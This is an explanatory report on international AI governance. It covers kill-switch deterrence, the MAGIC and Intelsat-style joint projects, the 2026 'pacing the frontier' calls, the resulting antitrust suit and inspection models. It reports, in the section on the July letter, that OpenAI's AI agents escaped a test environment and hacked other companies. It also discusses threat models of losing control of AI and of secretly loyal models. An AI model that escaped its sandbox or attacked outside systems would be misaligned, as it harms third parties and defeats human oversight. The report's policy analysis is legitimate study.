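But the threat may fail if carrying it out would do too much damage to the country that made it. His interviewer, drawing on the researcher Tom Davidson, suggested that China might break the deal, betting that the United States would not wreck its own economy to punish it. Suppose a government would lose 100 points if its rival's project ended in disaster or domination, and *L* points if it lost its own new compute. Pressing the switch makes sense only if the government thinks the chance of disaster or domination is above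 *L* per cent. If *L* is 5 when the deal begins, a modest suspicion is enough. If *L* has risen to 40 by the time AI runs much of the economy, the rival could take a one-in-three risk of disaster or domination and expect no response.

The two countries may also depend on AI to different degrees. If China would lose 10 points and the United States 40, China's threats would be more credible, and it could use them to win other concessions. Third countries would have no switch of their own but could still lose the AI services their economies relied on.

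Kokotajlo accepts that one side might test whether the other would carry out its threats. He argues that the other governments would hold back only if they thought the project was probably safe and would not be used to conquer them, and that they could base that judgement on years of open research. He considers this much better than the present race, even though their judgement could be wrong.

The worst case is a breakdown in which nobody destroys the new compute. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate of about a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. The race that followed could be much faster than one that began without a deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this matters little to someone who thinks extinction is already 99 per cent likely, but much more to someone who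 puts the risk at 10 per cent and thinks limited compute would otherwise prevent an intelligence explosion.

Power could also end up more concentrated than if there had been no deal. Kokotajlo says a single company might reach superintelligence within a month without anyone else knowing. Davidson would reduce this danger by letting software improve during the slowdown and building less compute. Kokotajlo calls that a reasonable alternative, but better software would be the easiest thing for covert projects to copy.

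## One international AI project

Plan A would keep AI companies separate and make them publish their research. Other proposals would merge frontier development into a single project, much as the Baruch Plan would have done with dangerous nuclear work. Some would have the United States and China build frontier AI together, so that neither had to fear the other's laboratories, while others would have the United States and its allies pool their resources and exclude China. Either kind of project would leave the world with very few developers, but an allied one would be as much an attempt to win the race as to end it.

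### MAGIC, a project for rivals

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a project that every country could join, including the United States and China. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a compute threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. Cloud companies would enforce the ban on their customers, and members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries that didn't join.

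Hausenloy and colleagues think that testing only the finished model would be too late, because a system might become dangerous during training. They want someone to watch the whole process and be able to stop it. This is a good argument for constant inspection but doesn't require a monopoly, since inspectors could also work in several companies' data centres. The stronger argument for a monopoly is that MAGIC would not have to hurry. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on only if they succeeded. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, adds that a global compute cap would keep MAGIC's researchers from being drawn into a race.

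Carlsmith's problem with secrets would be especially serious in a project shared by rivals, because American and Chinese researchers would be working on the same models. MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet, divide its scientists into groups that each knew only part of the work, and monitor their private lives. Anyone who leaked classified information could go to prison. The site would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore. Even so, a scientist who went home would remember what she had learned, and a contract forbidding similar work would do little to stop her if her own government wanted her to break it.

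Hausenloy and colleagues accept that wide membership makes a project harder to secure. They suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a few took part in the most advanced research, and that MAGIC should vet its findings before sharing them, even with members. A country might then give up frontier AI without having any researchers in MAGIC. In return, it would get a share of the benefits, starting with scientific and medical discoveries. This resembles the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, except that MAGIC would leave frontier AI with a single organisation.

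The paper also considers a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, because a single site might be slow to find new ideas. The network would spread the research more widely but would still be the only lawful developer.

### From CERN to fighter jets

People often call a joint project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose members share particle accelerators that few could afford alone. The phrase can mean a laboratory for safety research, one for socially useful AI, or one that trains frontier models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds CERN a poor model for the third kind, because particle physics has little military use while frontier AI may be a vital strategic asset. He thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, mainly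 because of the risk of theft.

Belfield prefers to compare the project with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies. Allies that contributed more got more of the technology and earlier deliveries. His version for AI is a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and Western companies. It would begin with a pilot project. If that went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Private developers could not then get the chips they needed to work at the frontier, so no ban would be necessary. Belfield says this would reduce the field "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

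The allies would have limited influence over that one project. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions after notifying or consulting them, since equal votes could produce deadlock or let the allies outvote the US. Allies could still object or leave, and they would have some leverage because the chip industry depends on the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. But the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China, so Belfield doubts that they could credibly threaten to build their own project.

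His partnership would therefore concentrate development, decisions and enforcement more than today's industry does. He compares it with two other futures, one in which a few enormous companies build the most advanced AI and one in which a single national government does. The partnership looks better than a purely American government project because allies and companies would want to know what they were paying for, which would make it harder for a president to use the project secretly.

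The partnership's financial advantage has weakened since Belfield wrote. He expected frontier data centres to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which might strain even the largest companies. Epoch AI's estimate of current spending suggests that companies can raise such sums without a partnership, so governments would need a better reason than cost to merge the companies.

Belfield also hopes the partnership could reassure China. Several governments would find it harder than one to hide a training run or plan a surprise attack, and the project could share redacted safety assessments or admit inspectors. But the same governments would be using their control of chips to keep China from the frontier, so Beijing might still consider the project a threat even if it believed everything the inspectors reported.

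### Is one Western project safer than several?

The research group Forethought concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though the group was very unsure.

Security is one of the best arguments for merging. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get more help from intelligence agencies. However, it would be a more tempting target, and foreign governments might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had. Forethought thinks the US government could secure several companies, or force them to secure themselves, but admits it has no special expertise in this.

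Western companies would also stop racing one another. If they pooled their chips, they might gain a longer lead over China and use part of it to work on safety. But China might merge its own projects in response, and pausing a project founded to beat China would be politically hard. Competition also helps safety in some ways. Companies look for faults in their competitors' models and publish safety research to appear responsible, and a monopoly would have less reason to do either.

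The main objection to a single project is that nobody outside it would have both the skill and the motive to expose its abuses. Its staff could more easily make its models secretly loyal to one official. The project would also have less reason to sell its best AI cheaply, or at all, so everyone else would have weaker tools to resist it. It would probably also be closer to the president than any one of several companies could be.

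Whether these dangers outweigh the benefits depends heavily on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of losing control is 8 per cent with several projects and that merging them would cut it by a quarter, to 6 per cent. If merging also raised the risk of dictatorship from 2 to 6 per cent, and the two outcomes were equally bad, merging would do more harm than good. But if the risk of losing control started at 60 per cent, cutting it by a quarter would lower it by 15 percentage points, far more than the 4 points added to the risk of dictatorship. Forethought puts the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent and doubts that merging would reduce it much. It accepts that someone more worried about misalignment, or about thieves spreading dangerous models, could reasonably prefer one project.

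Governments might centralise development whether or not it is a good idea. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests ways to make an American government project safer, without taking a position on whether governments should centralise. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or stop new training runs. Staff could trigger an emergency pause or raise concerns anonymously through a representative, and separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks. These rules would help most while the project was still weak enough for Congress to enforce them. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had become extremely powerful.

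### How a project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes the extreme version of that worry. The builders of the first AGI have to decide whom it will obey, and the obvious answer is the project's governing board. If that AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might control systems that could run most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. The board would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had intended to create one, and it would decide for itself whether to hand power back.

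Like Katzke and Futerman's warning about a race, this depends on AI progress being fast enough to leave everyone else behind. Forethought does not claim to know whether it will be.

Adding countries to the project would make a dictator less likely to take over from within, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could resist it. But it would also make the project harder for outsiders to resist. Foreign governments might restrain a purely American project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain would be less vulnerable to such pressure. Forethought still prefers a coalition because it considers rule by one person much worse than rule by several democracies.

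Forethought would not invite every country to govern the project. The United States would be unlikely to accept a global democracy, and Forethought worries that such a democracy might turn authoritarian. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 per cent. Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens matters far more than extending representation from hundreds of millions to 8 billion. That may be true of the range of moral views represented, but billions of people would still have no vote.

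Each country in the coalition would have a fixed share of the votes. Making votes proportional to population would let a country gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens, while giving every country one vote would give small countries far more power per person than large ones. Fixed, weighted votes would avoid both problems at first, but Forethought acknowledges that the weights could become badly outdated.

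The founders would therefore agree to renegotiate the whole arrangement after a set number of years. Finke found that past treaties rarely specified what should end them, and a set date would at least make members decide whether to continue. By then, AI might give members better advice, but they might also have much less power over the country hosting the project.

Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible promises that it would not violate their sovereignty. Otherwise they would have good reason to steal its models, neglect safety to catch up, or attack its data centres. Patell and Guest's work suggests that making the promises credible would be the hard part.

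### Did the United States give up control of Intelsat?

Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, is a useful test of interim terms. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone but chose to share it, both to win goodwill in developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent a monopoly by the American telephone company AT&T. The interim agreements it signed in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia promised later negotiations on permanent terms.

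The United States began with most of the votes, and a private American company called COMSAT managed the system. Over the next four decades, American control declined.

| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1964 | The United States has 60.1% of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5% |
| 1973 | Permanent terms cap its share at 40%, and COMSAT must give up management by 1979 |
| 1984 | Washington lets American companies launch rival international systems |
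| 1996 | COMSAT owns 19%, still the largest share |
| 2001 | Intelsat becomes a private company |

Even at the start, the United States needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes for important decisions. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States also needed the support of at least some Europeans. This gave the allies real influence. But if members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra votes needed for some decisions, including budgets and contracts, fell to 8.5 per cent, so Europe could not block those decisions forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

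So a dominant member gave up control, roughly on the schedule it had promised, but its reasons make the case less encouraging for AI. American negotiators expected their technological lead to shrink and their allies to bargain harder later, so they accepted less future influence in exchange for control over the early choices. They still tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. A country that expected AI to increase its lead would have the opposite incentive, and might sign interim terms and then refuse to replace them.

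The United States also needed its allies throughout, because a global satellite network was useless without ground stations in other countries, and those countries had to permit them. Today's AI leader needs foreign chips and chipmaking machines, which Forethought points out gives its allies even more leverage than they had over satellites. But the allies could lose much of that leverage once the project had enough chips, or once its AI could help build them at home.

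Intelsat also tied each country's votes to how much it used the system, which helps explain why the American share could keep falling after 1973 without new negotiations. If members had fixed their votes that year, the United States might still have held 40 per cent in 1996, about twice COMSAT's ownership share. Fixed votes would stop a country from seizing power through rapid growth, but would also stop others from gaining power as they caught up.

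Intelsat kept its privileges long after the United States lost its majority. *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, says that governments had in essence created an international monopoly. Many of Intelsat's owners also decided whether its competitors could operate in their countries. Anyone planning a rival system had to consult Intelsat about whether the system would cause Intelsat significant economic harm. Companies later complained that this meant giving sensitive information to a competitor. The governments in an AI project would have a similar conflict of interest if they owned the only frontier developer and also decided who else could train large models.

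Competition in telephone calls came mainly from fibre-optic cables, which the restrictions on rival satellites did not cover. The cables served 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996, according to GAO. A report to the U.S. Congress later argued that no satellite company should keep an intergovernmental structure and special privileges in such a competitive market. An AI project would try to stop outsiders from getting around its restrictions in a similar way. If a new method let them match its models with less compute, members would probably lower the threshold, as Hausenloy and colleagues recommend.

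### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on Intelsat. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would need its approval to use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train any other model. Permanent terms would replace the treaty within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner.

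The United States would own 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would be reserved for countries that followed the rules, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to ownership, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes.

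That safeguard could fail because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, at most 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes. The United States' 52 per cent would then give it at least 67.5 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds. If the companies' shares still counted in the total, the United States would need nearly 15 per cent more of the shares to reach two-thirds, almost exactly what the other founders owned. The main proposal also requires six of the nine founders to agree to a major decision, which would check the United States' power in either case, but the draft treaty leaves this condition out.

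The physical safeguards may be more reliable than the votes. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt each model and divide it among the founders, so that unlocking it would require six of them to agree. This should make it harder for the US government to take over the project, at least until the founders unlock a model to use it.

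Forethought tentatively prefers this plan to an American government project, regulated private companies or a project run by the United Nations. Its 2024 paper had a different emphasis, preferring several Western projects to one. In the 2026 plan, Forethought treats a temporary monopoly as an advantage because the project could slow down at dangerous moments without rivals overtaking it. Concentrated power is still one of Forethought's main worries. Forethought also tells the United States that joining would let it "entrench its dominance in AI". That gives the United States a reason to sign, but it also gives other countries a reason to examine the voting rules closely.

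### One base model, many sellers

A single project could leave some of the work to private companies. Forethought's 2024 paper suggests limiting the project to pre-training (the expensive first stage, which produces a general base model) and safety testing. Companies would then adapt the model and sell it. Belfield compares a similar scheme to a central enrichment plant that supplies fuel to many power stations.

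Suppose the project licenses its base model to 40 companies in 12 countries. One adapts it for hospitals in Brazil and another for farmers in India. No company has more than 10 per cent of sales, so customers have plenty of choice and the market looks competitive.

| Power | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Adapting the model for customers | 40 companies |
| Setting prices for finished products | 40 companies, after paying the project's fee |
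| Training the next base model | The project |
| Deciding when companies receive it | The project's governing board |
| Granting and cancelling licences | The board, unless a separate body does this |
| Using the strongest unreleased model | The project |

The licences spread income and practical knowledge, and let local companies meet needs that a distant monopoly might ignore. A hospital unhappy with its supplier could switch to any of the other 39. But if the project had hidden a bias in the base model, all 40 products might share it. And if the project doubled its fee, every supplier would face the same increase.

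The licensees would also be easy to control. A company that criticised the project could lose its licence and would then have no frontier model to use. Belfield proposes monitoring the companies to stop them from copying the model or making it dangerous. This is sensible, but it would give the project or its regulator another reason to inspect them. An independent licensing body with fixed, public rules could protect a company's right to use the current model, but the company would still be unable to train the next one.

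The project might also keep its best model for its own research and sell an older one. Forethought proposes a rule that could be adapted here, though it was designed for the leader among several projects. The leader would have to sell its competitors any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one (effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms). Buyers would be about a year behind if effective compute grew tenfold a year, and only a month behind if it grew tenfold in a month. But even in the faster case, the project would have a model trained with ten times as much effective compute as theirs, and that advantage might matter most then.

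## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI together

No government has set up a joint AI project of this kind. But in the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said their industry should slow down, and smaller companies objected that the leading companies would be the ones to benefit.

### From a letter to an accord

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, put the number at nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and younger companies such as Thinking Machines. They wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that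 became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

The signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone held back. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI said in a statement that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, as quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter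 Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

On 12 September, Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that a more capable group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

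1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law requires it.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

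Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised evaluators at OpenAI too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, and Elon Musk, who owns SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would be much weaker, because a company could still use its unreleased model to build the next one.

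The companies had not agreed on what "pacing" meant. Leicht and Singer list several possibilities, including capability thresholds and rules on how much compute a company may use for new systems. The think tank IFP also warns that the term is vague and could cover many different policies.

President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

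The talks with China have been separate from this. Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to discuss pacing frontier AI development. The two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, neither of which limits development.

At the end of November, Amodei outlined possible American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. OpenAI proposed its capability thresholds at the same time.

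Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but says companies are giving evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If companies withhold secrets from evaluators in their own country, they will be even more reluctant to show them to evaluators from a rival state.

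| Date in 2026 | Event | Who made a commitment | Limit on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees' letter | Nobody | None |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay and the replies | Anthropic and OpenAI, to admit evaluators | None |
| September | US–China dialogue and hotline | The two governments | None |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | None |
| 30 November | Proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic, which says it has taken first steps voluntarily | Proposed only |

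Only the dialogue and hotline are agreements between states. No rule in the table yet limits anyone's AI development, so there is no effect on concentration to measure. Any change in the leading companies' market share this autumn would have other causes.

### The smaller companies' objection

NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reported objections from companies behind the frontier. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, expects that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market. His institute, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates, would have to stay about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, where he estimates it is now.

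Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few laboratories with the most compute, capital and distribution. Perplexity, an American AI company, recommended scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. Both companies compete with larger ones and could lose business under the rules they criticise.

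Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two main American competition authorities, warned that companies shut out of the market might have to sell themselves to a leader or close. His job at the commission was to protect competition between companies, which did not require him to judge whether AI could escape human control. NPR discloses that it receives money from Anthropic.

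The companies calling for a slowdown have interests too. Anthropic has confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, and investors would presumably pay more for a company whose lead looked secure. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only that careful companies wouldn't fall behind competitors that rushed ahead. But a company six months behind could read this as a promise that the leaders would keep their lead.

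Self-interest does not explain everything the leaders did. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators does not restrict its competitors, and some employees who signed the July letter work for companies that a freeze might hurt. The public record is consistent with sincere fear, commercial calculation or both. Knowing Amodei's motives for certain would still not show how a particular rule would affect Cohere.

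The critics were also attacking a stricter proposal than Amodei's. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Frosst's objection is also incomplete, because Cohere could narrow its distance from the leading companies if only they slowed down. A slowdown locks in the leaders only if it also holds back the companies behind them. A law could do that, as could chip suppliers that sold only to participants, or large customers that insisted on safety checks only the leaders could afford.

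### A freeze, a ceiling and an approval process

An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on the rule. AI capability is measured in months of progress at today's pace. The leader is at 6 and the follower is at 0, so the follower is six months behind, like Bellamy's institute. Without a limit, both make 12 months of progress in a year.

Under a freeze, neither the leading company nor the follower may improve its models. Under a ceiling, anyone may improve up to a common level, which either stays where the leader is now or rises at half today's pace. Under an approval process, a regulator allows each company at most two steps a year, each worth three months of progress, and the evidence for each step costs $100 million. The leader can easily pay for both steps from its annual revenue of $10 billion, while the follower, with revenue of $400 million, can afford only one.

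| Rule | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Freeze on everyone | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ceiling at the leader's present level | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Ceiling rising at half today's pace | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Approval at $100 million a step | 12 | 3 | 9 |

The **freeze** leaves the gap at six months, the same as with no limit, but the gap matters more when the second developer can't catch up to the leader's current level, so this result doesn't refute Bellamy. For example, a bank that needs a model at level 4 has one possible supplier today. Without a freeze, it would have two in four months, and the leader would have to start competing on price. With a freeze, it has only one until the freeze ends. The leader keeps the tasks that only its model can do, though it gains no new ones.

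A freeze would also prevent the follower from overtaking the leader. The leading company in frontier AI has changed often since 2024, so the date of the freeze would determine which company stayed ahead.

The ceiling lets the follower close the gap in six months if it stays at the leader's present level, or in the full year if it rises at half today's pace. The leader would still have more customers, money and data centres. It could also buy chips while it waited, then pull away once the ceiling rose or disappeared. The forum post *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* lists this kind of stockpiling among the unsettled design questions.

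A ceiling is less safe than a freeze in one respect, because it lets more companies reach the highest permitted level. Inspectors then have more models to watch, and thieves have more places to steal from. Someone who thinks today's best models are already dangerous might accept less competition so that fewer companies have them.

The approval process widens the gap between the two companies from six months to nine, although its rules are the same for both. Two approvals cost the leader 2 per cent of its revenue but would cost the follower half of its revenue. If the regulator instead charged each company 2 per cent of revenue, the follower would pay $8 million for the year, take both steps and stay six months behind. Public money could cover the rest of the cost of the approvals. Letting followers skip the evidence for capability levels that others had already reached would be cheaper, but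 two equally capable models can have different faults.

Amodei's proposals contain elements of more than one of these. Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators would probably cost smaller companies more relative to their size, so they could work like the approval process unless the law made allowances for smaller developers. The effect of a speed limit would depend on its wording. If it barred each company from advancing by more than six months' worth of progress in a year, the leader would reach 12 and the follower 6, which preserves the ranking. If it instead set a single cap for the whole industry that rose over time, the frontier would slow by the same amount but the follower could catch up.

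### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which reduced the value of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

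The complaint relies mainly on the public exchange of 12 September, when the other three companies' leaders responded to Amodei's essay. It also cites the July letter as evidence that coordination began earlier, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety. They also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption from competition law, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). They object to companies restraining one another by private agreement, which they call a "shortcut".

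Much will depend on whether the companies made an agreement. American law lets competitors reach the same decision separately, and a three-word post from Musk is weak evidence of an agreement. The plaintiffs would presumably need to show that the companies had made commitments to one another.

If they did, a court would have to decide how strictly to judge the agreement. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects, and judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Department of Justice and the FTC should promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, the more lenient test. An agreement to develop AI more slowly might be harder to defend than shared research, because it looks more like an agreement to sell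 less. Months before the lawsuit, Felstead (2026) had warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competition law might prevent a coordinated pause.

Amodei also saw the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. That position is easy to defend for admitting evaluators, which each company can do on its own, but harder to defend for a joint limit on progress.

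The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October, according to Koenig (2026) in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. A judge refused the request to separate, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. This procedural ruling did not decide whether the companies had made an agreement or broken the law.

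The subscribers and the smaller companies fear different things. If the four defendants alone slowed down, subscribers might get worse products for their money while Cohere and the Institute of Foundation Models caught up. A law that froze the whole industry would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than coordinating with each other, but it would cause the outcome Bellamy fears.

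The legal route also affects who decides. With a broad waiver, a few companies could set the industry's pace between themselves, but otherwise they need legislation or the government's cooperation. Leicht points out that the president might also be able to use competition law to stop companies from coordinating, which would give a single opponent of pacing a good deal of influence over whether it happens.

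### What Amodei wants from China

Trump wrote that China was the only one happy about a slowdown. The worry is that a follower outside the agreement would overtake the leader. In the earlier example, a six-month gap disappears in a year if the leader moves at half speed and the follower continues at full speed, or in six months if the leader stops completely. A Chinese developer might take longer if, as Kokotajlo thinks, much of China's progress comes from copying American work.

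China's foreign ministry called the proposals "fearmongering", though a government can benefit from a policy it condemns. Singer thinks China's position reflects its rivalry with the United States and may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic danger in their own models.

Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, would avoid the problem by negotiating a freeze with China. According to NPR, she wants both countries to stop training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that leading AI will not escape human control.

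Amodei says any agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating would not threaten the other side's military survival. An incident hotline easily meets the second condition, because if China failed to report an accident, the United States would be less well informed but no weaker. A freeze like Rice's could hardly meet it, because a country that secretly kept training might gain a decisive lead. Inspectors would therefore have to be able to detect secret training.

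As in Coe and Vaynman's model, the easiest agreements to reach with China would be those that need the least inspection. They would create little new power but would also barely slow AI.

Amodei also wants to keep China behind. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models better against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model). These measures would make it harder for China to use an American slowdown to catch up. They also mean that a common ceiling would help followers less than it appears to, because a follower that cannot buy chips or learn from the leader's models may never reach it.

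The Chinese state newspaper China Daily complained of a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. China has an obvious interest in saying so, but the order of Amodei's steps partly supports the complaint. Companies in democracies could agree on standards and limits before anyone negotiated with China, although Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

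Admitting China would address its complaint but wouldn't help most other countries. Under Rice's freeze, development would resume only when both Washington and Beijing were satisfied. Canada and the United Arab Emirates would have no say in that decision, much like the members outside the council in the MIRI draft. A common ceiling would at least let Canada's Cohere and the Emirates' Institute of Foundation Models catch up with the leading American and Chinese developers, whereas a freeze would keep them behind until two foreign governments agreed to end it.

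## Evaluating a rival's AI without taking its secrets

A ceiling on AI capability would help a company like Cohere catch up only if somebody could tell when a model had reached it. Rival states would have to test each other's models, and Carlsmith's argument about concentration depends heavily on the assumption that such tests would reveal too much. If an evaluator could reach a verdict that the United States and China both believed, without learning how the developer built the model, the two countries could keep separate laboratories and private methods.

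*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers how states might evaluate a rival's AI without taking its secrets, for five families of AI agreement. Nuclear inspectors have been trying to do something similar for decades.

### Neighbours who inspect each other

In the 1970s and early 1980s, military governments in Argentina and Brazil were expanding nuclear programmes that could have led to weapons. In 1991 the two countries, by then democracies, founded the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Engineers from each country inspect the other's sites (Dunlap 2022, *ABACC to the future*). They have regular jobs at nuclear facilities, so they often know the machinery better than IAEA inspectors do. Senior posts come in pairs, one for each country,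 and each country pays half of a budget of about $5 million.

ABACC lists 98 inspectors, 75 facilities and 119 inspections for 2025. It has carried out more than 3,500 inspections since its founding, over 350 of them unannounced (Marzo, 2025). Argentina and Brazil have kept separate nuclear industries throughout.

Argentina and Brazil had built some trust before they let each other's inspectors in. The two governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and a technical group later met every month to work out a common system of accounting for nuclear material. ABACC's directors told Dunlap that the agency had needed compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and two governments willing to accept strict inspections. One of them doubted that the arrangement would work elsewhere. American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from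 any other two countries, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* But contacts between their governments on AI have been much more limited.

In April 2004 Brazil stopped IAEA inspectors from seeing many of the centrifuges at its new uranium enrichment plant in Resende. Brazil said the navy's centrifuge design, which uses magnetic bearings, gave it a commercial advantage. In October it let inspectors see pipes and valves but hid other parts behind panels, according to the Arms Control Association.

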